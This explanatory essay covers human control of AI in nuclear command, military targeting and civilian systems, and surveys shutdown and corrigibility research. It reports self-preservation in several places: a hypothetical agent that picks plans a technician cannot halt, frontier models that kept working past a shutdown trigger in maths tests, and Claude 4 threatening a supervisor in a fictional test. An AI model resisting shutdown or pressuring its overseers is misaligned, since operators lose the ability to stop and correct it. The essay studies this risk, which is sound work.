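| US report to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop", in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use |

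The statement with China is about the decision itself, so Lin's automated chain would comply with it because a leader still decides at the end. The quoted part of the US statute covers what happens after the president has decided, and it is a policy statement that uses the word "should". Only the two 2022 texts and the 2026 report cover the information that reaches the president.

The Trump administration's 2026 wording leaves out the phrase "all actions critical to", which in the 2022 policy required a person to take part in every critical action. Under the new wording, an official could argue that one person somewhere in the process is enough. The Arms Control Association treats the 2026 wording as a reaffirmation of the 2022 policy, and it may be no more than that.

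Even the older wording does not specify which actions are critical. Depp and Scharre ask whether an officer may hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack, or must first examine the data and form a separate judgement. They want Congress to require the human role by law so that a later administration could not drop it. Congress set a precedent in the 1980s, when it required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences.

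Other nuclear powers use looser language. Britain promises "human political control" of its weapons. China called for human control of all relevant weapons systems in its November 2025 white paper, and Russia told the 2026 treaty conference that human judgement plays a "decisive role". India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle. According to the factsheet, the major nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and are not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice.

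### Why a government might automate the launch

Russia reportedly still has a system called Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s in case an attack killed its leaders. As Depp and Scharre describe it, someone must first activate it. If its sensors then detect nuclear explosions, it waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none comes, it bypasses the normal chain of command and passes launch authority to a fairly junior officer.

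A human therefore makes the last decision even in Perimeter. But that officer would be deciding because a machine had concluded that the country was under nuclear attack and its commanders were dead, and probably couldn't check either conclusion.

Perimeter was also meant to make a mistaken launch less likely. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Automating a late step in the chain can therefore give people more time at earlier ones. But an accident could then start a war that no leader had ordered.

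Depp and Scharre report that some American analysts have proposed a similar system for the United States, so Lin's claim that nobody serious wants to automate the decision is a little too strong. War games also suggest that the idea can appeal to people under pressure. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University and two colleagues ran games in which 580 players acted as the leaders of a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a team's nuclear command network was vulnerable to cyber attack and whether the team had a cyber weapon to use against the rival's network.

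Schneider and her colleagues reported in 2023 that teams with a vulnerable network did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Some instead gave subordinates advance authority to launch, or automated the launch, so that a cyber attack could not prevent retaliation. This worried the researchers less than teams that trusted their own cyber weapons too much and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

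Players in a game risk nothing, so we cannot infer from these results how often a real government would automate its launch. The results do show that people can arrive at the idea by reasoning about survival, without being enthusiastic about AI. Depp and Scharre recommend addressing the same fear by making the retaliatory forces harder to destroy.

### Which automation would help

Lin offers five principles. People remain the most important part of nuclear command. A government should judge AI together with its whole nuclear posture, including which weapons it has and when it plans to fire them. International limits on AI are unlikely because inspectors could not verify compliance. Each country can reduce the risks of its own AI through restraint. Some AI can increase human control, for example by checking the identity of anyone who approaches a weapon.

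To help governments choose, Lin lists six signs that a use is less risky. The table applies them to two possible uses.

| Sign of lower risk | Predicting which missile parts will fail | Merging warning data during an apparent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Usually | No |
| Businesses do something similar | Yes, airlines do | Hardly |
| People have time to review the output | Days | Minutes |
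| People can check the output against the facts | A technician can inspect the part | Not fully until the missiles arrive or fail to |
| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes | Only if officers still receive the original data |
| Someone can limit the damage from a failure | Yes | Only before a launch |

The experts disagree most about early warning. Depp and Scharre count better warning among the main benefits of AI, because a government that trusts its sensors has less reason to fear a surprise attack. The Arms Control Association, in *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), considers AI premature even for finding patterns in warning data. Nobody has records of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so engineers would have to use simulations, and the software might learn warning signs that don't exist in reality. The association wants a person to carry every result from the warning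 system to the separate system that authorises a launch, so that an error in one cannot pass directly to the other.

That requirement is sensible, but it protects a country only if the person can reject the software's conclusion. Someone who merely retypes the conclusion into another computer would meet the requirement but only slow the process down.

There is more agreement that using AI to hunt for an enemy's submarines or mobile missile launchers could be destabilising. A country that fears losing those weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to use them early. Lin and Shanahan both warn of this, and no promise about human control addresses it, because the software that finds the submarine does not launch anything. Depp and Scharre add that a government should not put nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base. A government could send such a drone on patrol before deciding to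 attack, and if the radio link failed, nobody could control what happened next.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million per year, instead of sorting uses in this way. Each country would decide how to stay below the ceiling. The idea comes from civil nuclear power, where in 1986 the US regulator set a benchmark of fewer than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

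Engineers would use an event tree to check whether a design meets the ceiling, multiplying the chances of each safeguard failing. Suppose an AI generates false evidence of an attack once every ten years. Backup systems miss the error one time in 100, officers who check the original data miss it one time in 100, and leaders act on the resulting warning one time in 100. The annual risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million. If the officers see only the AI's summary and accept it half the time, the risk rises to 1 in 200,000, even though the same number of people take part.

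The calculation explains well why what people in the chain can check matters more than how many of them there are. It is weaker as a rule for governments because nobody knows the real probabilities. Even after eighty years without an accidental launch, an annual risk as high as about 1 in 27 cannot be ruled out with 95 per cent confidence. Saltini and Pan accept that countries may find the risk impossible to quantify, but argue that trying would still show how little a promise of human control guarantees. They also object that bans on particular kinds of AI are hard to verify, but a rival's estimate of its own accident risk would be at least as hard to check.

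### The report about a Chinese ship

A false report from the spring of 2026 nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which draws on CNN's account, reports that an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to format the report, and sent it up the chain of command. The report looked like any other intelligence report, and commanders treated it as accurate.

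Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints CNN's account of what followed. An armed team was already preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's role and found that it had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

An analyst chose to send the report, and commanders chose to act on it. Each of them could have stopped the process, and nobody had given a machine authority to decide. But the commanders apparently did not know at first that the central claim came from a chatbot.

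Much about the incident remains unknown. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. Neither that article nor The Maritime Executive's names the chatbot or explains why officials looked again. If they routinely examine the evidence before a boarding, the safeguards worked, though late, but if one person happened to be suspicious, the United States was lucky. How close the two countries came to war is one source's opinion, and China might have answered a boarding with only a protest.

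Three Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and the Minab strike, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Their letter attributes the false report to US Special Operations Command Pacific, but it cites press reports and so does not independently confirm what happened.

A year before CNN's report, Shanahan had recommended that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. A similar rule for all intelligence might have led the commanders to ask for the manifest sooner. But if most analysts use AI to format their reports, most reports will carry the disclosure, and readers will soon ignore it. A more useful disclosure would distinguish harmless formatting from an AI's identification of cargo that nobody has checked against the manifest, which is a reason to wait.

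### What an alarm is worth

A leader who receives a warning needs to know how likely it is to be true, which depends on the prior chance of an attack as well as the sensor's reliability. A hypothetical satellite system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm on any given day. If the chance of an attack on a quiet day is one in a million, false alarms are about 100 times as common as real ones, so an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that day might be 1 in 1,000, the same alarm has about a 91 per cent chance of being real.

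Software that reports "attack detected, 99 per cent confidence" both on a quiet day and in a crisis would badly mislead the leader on the quiet day. The briefing should therefore state what the sensors detected, how often they have been wrong and what is still unconfirmed. It should also tell the leader that the estimate for the crisis depends partly on a guess about the enemy's intentions.

The United States requires two independent methods of sensing, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm a missile attack. If a radar as reliable as the satellites also shows missiles on the quiet day, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1 to about 99 per cent. This holds only if the two systems fail for unrelated reasons. The second alarm is no further evidence of an attack if the same training tape feeds both displays.

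Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should also require two AI systems with different algorithms and different training data. That would help if one system had a fault, but both might have the same blind spot if engineers trained them on similar simulations.

The radar can also show that the alarm is false. In the crisis, if the missiles should be above the horizon by now and the radar detects nothing, the chance of a real attack falls from 91 to about 9 per cent. The leader has to be able to wait several minutes to learn this. Faster software can provide some of that time by shortening the earlier steps, provided that officials give the saved minutes to the leader instead of bringing the deadline forward.

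A country can gain far more time by changing its forces. Missiles in silos are vulnerable to a first strike, which creates pressure to launch them on warning, while submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack has landed. Lin points out that giving up silo missiles would reduce the danger from false alarms, though he takes no position on whether the United States should do so. Commanders who want to board a cargo ship have an easier choice, because they can wait. A ship moving at 15 knots travels 15 nautical miles in an hour, and someone can read the manifest in that time.

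## Will an AI system accept being stopped?

Commanders can call off a boarding because their sailors will turn back when ordered to. The operator of the hypothetical ship can cancel a launch because the countdown is a fixed program, and pressing the button ends it. A system that pursues a goal may be harder to stop. It compares actions by how far each would advance the goal, and it usually can't advance the goal once it is switched off.

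Suppose a company runs a cyber-defence agent, an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, and scores it by how many malicious programs it removes from the network. The agent compares two plans. The first would remove ten programs, but there is an even chance that a technician will halt the work halfway, so the agent expects to remove 7.5. The second would remove nine and give the technician no way to halt it. An agent that counts only removals will choose the second plan, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a remark by Stuart Russell, one of its authors, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that a machine can't complete its task once it has been switched off.

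The philosopher Elliott Thornley turned this reasoning into a theorem in 2024. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if it kept running will reliably act to prevent its own shutdown. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the switch, apart from the consequences. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent that gives weight to people's wishes would care, at least once somebody had asked it to stop. The request would also be evidence that continuing might do harm. He compares such an agent to his dog, which drops something it wants to eat when told to.

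This is a good reply to anyone who thinks resistance is inevitable. But dogs learn to drop things through training, so developers would have to train the agent to respect people's wishes, then check whether the training had worked.

### Three ways to stop a system

The company could stop its agent by cutting the power to the computer it runs on. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, distinguish this kind of shutdown, which takes effect whatever the agent does, from one that the agent must choose to obey. Cutting the power may be dangerous if the agent is running an electricity network, and it achieves little if the agent has already passed its work to agents on other machines.

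The company could also give the agent an account with limited permissions, and close the account if something goes wrong. This works regardless of the agent's goals, as long as the agent can't change its own permissions and the software that enforces them has no serious faults.

A third possibility is to train the agent to stop when told. Such an agent could finish restoring a database before it stopped, which would be safer than losing power in the middle. However, a learned disposition is harder to check than a switch, because the company can only infer it from how the agent behaves in tests, and the agent may behave differently in a situation that the tests did not cover.

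### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors asked whether designers could give a system an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the machine off. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it has incomplete information about what that is.

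Suppose an agent finds an intruder on a hospital's server and could take the server offline. Doing so is worth +60 to the hospital if it would rather lose the server for a night than leave the intruder inside, and −40 if it would rather keep the server running. The agent considers the two preferences equally likely, and an administrator knows which one the hospital has.

If the agent acts at once, the average value is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it asks and the administrator always answers correctly, the hospital gains 60 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 30, so the agent does better by asking.

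If the administrator gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 0.5 × 60 × (1 − *e*) − 0.5 × 40 × *e*, which simplifies to 30 − 50*e*. At an error rate of 10 per cent, asking is worth 25. At 40 per cent it is worth 10, the same as acting at once, and above that the agent does better by not asking.

The threshold falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident that the action is good.

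| Agent's confidence | Value of acting at once | Value of asking someone who never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 30 | 40% |
| 90% | 50 | 54 | 6.9% |
| 99% | 59 | 59.4 | 0.7% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never does worse by asking a perfectly rational person before it acts, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. They do not want machines to defer to everybody. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But an agent that is confident and wrong would also deny an off switch to a competent administrator.

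Of the two kinds of human error in this game, only wrong refusals can make asking a worse choice for the agent than acting. If the administrator approves everything, asking is worth as much as acting, so the agent has no reason to avoid asking. An operator who approves by reflex, as many of Anthropic's testers seem to have done, therefore gives the agent no incentive to resist, but doesn't protect the hospital.

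Designers might try to make the agent less certain than the evidence warrants, so that it asks a human more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this gives the agent a stronger incentive to leave its off switch working but makes it less useful, and that the loss of usefulness is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from.

### Where the result breaks down

The proof assumes that the person makes one decision, that asking causes no loss, and that the person has all the relevant information the machine has. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that minor changes to such assumptions can remove the incentive to defer. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a machine learns a person's preferences while serving them. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off.) For example, if the intruder is copying records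 and waiting for the hospital's administrator causes a loss of more than 15, an agent facing a 10 per cent error rate does better by acting at once.

Machines often have information that people lack. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. The assistant has information about whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, and the user knows which system the computer has. The four combinations of code and system are equally likely.

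| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer has the old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer has the new system** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, without saying whether its code is old or new, the user should approve only on the new system, for an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The user does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even a perfectly rational user would gain if the assistant sometimes ran code without asking.

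But if the assistant tells the user which code it has, the user can approve the two matching combinations and reject the others, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Informing the user therefore works best in this example. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if it can tell the person everything it has observed. They also show that giving the person somewhat more information, or allowing only limited communication, can make the assistant defer less.

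The person's answer may also misrepresent what they want. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel that could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always accurate. If the chance of an inaccurate answer is more than about 1.2 per cent, the assistant does better by booking without asking. That threshold is low, because people mishear, lie and deceive themselves. Neth adds that when answers can be wrong, whether the assistant defers depends on its starting beliefs about the user's preferences, which may be as hard to specify as the preferences themselves.

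Programmers can get those beliefs wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which errors in a machine's model of human values remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Suppose the hospital agent's model includes stolen records and repair costs but not patients waiting for medicine. If the administrator tells the agent to leave the server running, nothing in the model explains the order, so the agent may treat it as a mistake. Errors in the model are most likely in the cases where people most need to correct the agent.

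In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect in simulations. Robots whose models left out something people cared about obeyed less than they should have, while robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more. They also argue against blind obedience, because a robot that correctly infers what an imperfect person wants can serve them better than one that follows every order. But they recommend that designers err on the side of obedience until the models improve.

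Learning may weaken an agent's incentive to defer even if the model is sound. An agent that starts at 50 per cent confidence and studies the hospital's past decisions may reach 99 per cent, and then it will defer only if people hardly ever make mistakes. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that uncertainty can't guarantee that a machine will keep deferring, because the machine may do better by learning what it can from people and then acting on its own. People lose little if it has learned their preferences correctly, but if it hasn't, they can no longer rely on its uncertainty to make it stop.

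### Putting obedience first

Some researchers try to make obedience independent of whether the system expects to benefit from it. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate objectives, including deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch and telling the truth. The agent's task comes last, and no amount of success at it can make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the off-switch game, even when the person and the machine have different information.

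The agent would then obey a mistaken administrator as readily as a careful one. For most security systems this is probably the right compromise, as long as the hospital controls who can give the order. But the proof applies to an agent that already has these objectives, and does not establish that a developer can train them into a large language model.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to be neutral about how long they run. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and some could prolong the game by reaching a button. They learned to collect coins efficiently in whatever time they had, and chose more or less at random between a short game and a long one. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities, because the agent still chooses at random when the longer game offers far more coins. A company might accept this waste in an agent with access to weapons or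 power stations, but probably not in one that sorts email.

### Interruptions that teach the wrong lesson

Stopping a system can also change what it learns. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries different actions and repeats those that bring the most reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot goes out in the rain, a worker shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, the robot therefore earns an average of 0.5 per trip, less than it earns for sorting. It learns to stay indoors, although the owner wanted it to fetch boxes whenever the weather allowed.

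The worker's interventions have become part of the task the robot is learning, even though the robot has not resisted anybody. In another setting, a machine might learn to avoid interruptions by interfering with the switch. Orseau and Armstrong therefore want the machine to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Whether interruptions affect what the robot learns depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of stepping outside from the best action the robot could take next, which is carrying a box, even if the worker has just forced the robot to stop. The interruptions therefore do not distort the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually took, so the forced stops lower the estimate towards 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by having it use an action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

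The proofs in "Safely Interruptible Agents" require the stop button to fail occasionally while the robot is learning. If the button always worked from the start, the robot might never explore enough to learn its task. Designers can make the chance of failure small, and it must shrink towards zero over time. Occasional failures may be tolerable in a warehouse robot but not in one that carries explosives.

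The method also assumes that the designer has specified the reward correctly, and it does not make the machine prepare for an interruption. If the owner switches the robot off at two every morning, the robot ought to put down its boxes first, but Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to make it do so. They also do not know whether designers can easily make every algorithm safe in this sense. They mention policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly use methods of this kind to train language models.

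### What it would mean to be in control

Carey and Everitt define the properties a system needs for people to control whether it shuts down. The table applies them to the hospital's agent.

| Property | Definition | How the agent could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | If the person asks for shutdown, the system and any agents it has created shut down | It stops, but a program it started on another machine keeps running |
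| Vigilance | The person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect continuing to be worse | A misleading report persuades the administrator to let it continue |
| Caution | Shutting the system down would not, on average, leave the person worse off than an agreed neutral level | The hospital's drug orders now run through it, so they would stop too |

Vigilance is a property of the person, but the system must ensure it, for instance by not deceiving them. Caution prevents an obedient system from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that a system with all three properties will, on average, leave the person no worse off than the neutral level. Obedience here means obeying every time, including in situations that would not normally arise.

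Carey and Everitt contrast this with a system that shuts down whenever it should, regardless of what anyone tells it. Their example is a chatbot that has worked out what its user really wants. It manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user says, but still gets the right result. If the user came to care mainly about being obeyed, the chatbot would carry on as before. They test for control by asking whether people would still get what they wanted if they changed their minds.

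Engineers can't easily turn the definitions into a design, because vigilance and caution both refer to what is really good for the person. If engineers could specify that completely, they would have much less need of an off switch. The definitions are more useful for planning tests. For example, the hospital could check whether anything keeps running after a shutdown and whether the wards can still order drugs.

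### How models have responded in tests

Thorstad summarises an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

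Explicit instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told the models to comply, the rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that they could eliminate the resistance in three leading models by strengthening the request and explaining how to comply. The resistance also disappeared when they gave as the reason that a more capable system would replace the model. A model that was trying to survive should, if anything, have resisted more when given that reason. Much of the original behaviour therefore seems to come from a conflict between the instruction to finish the problems and the instruction to stop.

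That explanation fits less well with a test that Anthropic reported in 2025. Its Claude 4 model, working in a fictional company, threatened a supervisor to prevent its own shutdown. A single invented scenario can't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

Thorstad argues that such tests are weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe. The maths test had nothing important at stake and only one kind of task, and most of the remaining resistance came from a single model. These objections are fair, but an administrator needs much more than the absence of catastrophe. If a company orders 1,000 agents to stop and 2 per cent carry on, 20 are still running. In an emergency, somebody will probably type "stop" without explaining how or why.

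All these models date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current models would comply. They do show that whether a model obeys can depend on how people word the order. A company can still stop an agent that misreads an order to stop if it keeps the agent's power supply and permissions outside the agent's control.

### Keeping control of the whole loop

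People can lose control even if the agent always stops. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The people in control must also be able to change their goals and cope with obstacles, and the parts of their organisation must not work against each other. By this definition, people can lose control even when no machine gains it, and they can lose it to systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

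The definition is so broad that a farmer whose crops fail in a drought has lost some control, even though no computer is involved. It may also be too weak a standard for weapons, because a navy could achieve all its goals with a ship that would have ignored an order to stop. But it covers a danger that the off-switch game leaves out.

Suppose the hospital first lets its agent monitor the network, then decide which alerts matter, and finally make the repairs. Each change saves time, and the administrator can still switch the agent off. But the hospital has now handed over all three parts of the loop, and after a few years the staff may have lost their skills, as Bainbridge warned. The administrator might then be unable to use the off switch safely, because the staff wouldn't know when to use it or how to run the network afterwards.

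## How governments have worded the requirement

Governments have to decide in advance, and in general terms, how much control people must keep over systems that officials will rarely see in use. The main texts are a Pentagon directive, a British defence policy, one article of the European Union's AI Act, and a report that states negotiated at the UN.

| Text | Who must exercise control | When | Over what | What automation it permits |
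|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Commanders and operators | No fixed moment | The use of force | Autonomous weapons, most of them after a senior review |
| British defence policy (2022) | People, to a degree that suits the context | Across the weapon's life | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Autonomous weapons that run within limits people have set |
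| EU AI Act, Article 14 (2024) | Trained staff of the organisation using the system | While the system is in use | High-risk civilian AI systems | Any degree that staff can oversee and interrupt |
| UN draft, December 2025 | People in a responsible chain of command | Before and during use | The weapon's use and effects | Autonomous weapons limited in targets, time, area and number of attacks |
| UN report, September 2026 | People, though "human" now describes only the judgement | Disputed | Compliance with the law in armed conflict | Autonomous weapons that can comply with the law |

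None of the military texts requires a person to approve each attack.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". In *Human-Machine Interaction* (2018), a paper for the UN talks, the United States said that no fixed level suits every situation. It also said that commanders can exercise judgment over the use of force without manually controlling a weapon, by deciding where, when and why to use it.

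The directive is more exact about procedure. It requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon formally develops it, and a similar panel to approve it again before troops receive it. The panel checks, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or get input from an operator.

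Weapons that fire only at targets an operator has selected are exempt from this review, and so are supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. On the hypothetical ship, approval mode would need no review, and veto mode would probably qualify for the ship-defense exemption. Fully automatic mode would need a review because nobody supervises it.

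The directive mostly follows the third view, in which machines may make decisions and people keep control through limits and testing. It also borrows from the second, because it requires clear displays and trained operators. It doesn't set a minimum time for a veto, so reviewers could approve half a second if they found it appropriate. It doesn't cover software such as Maven, which recommends targets to an officer. Because the directive is a department policy, a later secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

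British policy has a similar gap. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which the Ministry of Defence published in June 2022, opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry explains that such involvement could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand, so the desert drone in its box might well comply, even though the British wording sounds stricter than the American. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon. The government declined, which makes it harder to say which weapons the policy applies to.

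### A stop button for civilian systems

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to Shneiderman's aim of raising automation and human control together. It lets companies automate but requires them to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or similar control. The Act separately requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

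The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. In Skitka's experiments, training people about the bias only partly worked, which gives some reason to doubt that awareness is enough.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can exempt the police and border authorities where they consider the rule disproportionate. Skitka's pairs, who worked together, caught no more errors than individuals did, but two officers who check a match separately may do better if they look at different evidence.

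The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so software that only defends a power company's network probably wouldn't be subject to Article 14. Within security, the article mainly matters for policing, migration and border control. If a border force and an army bought the same camera software, only the border force would have to comply with the article.

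The border force still has time to meet these duties. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The UN draft of December 2025

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they first restricted landmines. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a text. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, leaving open whether it would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a single "rolling text" of these elements for more than two years.

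The version of 18 December 2025, published as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over these weapons. It was provisional, but it listed measures that gave the phrase some content:

- People assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting its types of targets, duration, area and number of attacks.
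- The weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention.
- Someone can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- It operates only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

The desert drone meets most of these requirements because it has limits on area, time and number of attacks. Jamming might block its recall signal, but a timer that disables the drone would satisfy the wording. The draft therefore treated limits set in advance as a large part of control, as Wood does, though it required more of them than he might.

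In March 2026, the United States delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The delegation argued that existing law does not require the stricter standards and that they could needlessly restrict lawful weapons.

Care and control are different requirements. A commander who checks everything before launching the desert drone has acted with care, but has no control if refugees then arrive and nobody can recall the drone.

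### Moving one word

A compromise suggested by in den Bosch in August 2026 changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", so that "human" applied only to judgement. His draft added that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that the attack would be lawful.

The group spent much of its last week arguing over this. An automatic transcript of one session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows why delegates cared about the order of three words.

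Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously. It said that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Britain also supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only some of the controls that keep a weapon lawful. For example, an interlock that blocks fire into an airliner corridor is a control even though no person operates it at that moment.

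Pakistan replied that only people set the area, the duration and the target profile, so a text that mentions "control" without "human" could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the earlier draft or a stronger one. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the next sentence of the text made clear that people exercise the control.

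Greece had a point, since the order of the words matters little if the text says that human beings exercise control. The condition that follows matters more, because Pakistan and Norway both feared that a decision made before launch would satisfy it. Pakistan warned that a state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, regardless of whether it could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway pointed out that the laws of war require constant care, which includes reassessing an attack when circumstances change.

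Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control. If the law requires a new judgement at some point, somebody must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then.

Norway's answer deals with Singapore's example fairly well. Nobody can reassess an attack on a missile that is three seconds away, so the law would hardly require it. The desert drone is different because it searches for half an hour, and the refugees may arrive in the tenth minute. On Norway's reading, the drone's commander needs a way to learn about them and recall it, or the drone has to detect the change itself. Israel wanted to delete the condition about people determining lawfulness, and to require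 only that the weapon's use be lawful.

Despite its campaign for a ban, the ICRC agreed in the same session that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. It said people must control the weapon's effects in a specific attack.

Delegates also argued about whether the list of measures was compulsory. Canada and Israel saw it as a set of tools states could choose from. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. The chair's suggestions had dropped the limit on the number of attacks, and Norway and Nigeria asked to restore it. Norway thought the limit was a very practical way to require new authorization from the commander before a weapon could make further attacks.

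Words such as "predictable" caused similar trouble. In another United Nations transcript from that week, Australia and Singapore asked to add "adequately" or "sufficiently" before "predictable". This is reasonable, because no weapon is perfectly predictable, but the qualifier leaves each army to decide how often its drones may make errors such as mistaking a bus for a rocket launcher.

### What states agreed on 4 September

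The group adopted its report by consensus that Friday night. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that In den Bosch later told a preparatory meeting that the report required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law in armed conflict, and specified how people exercise them.

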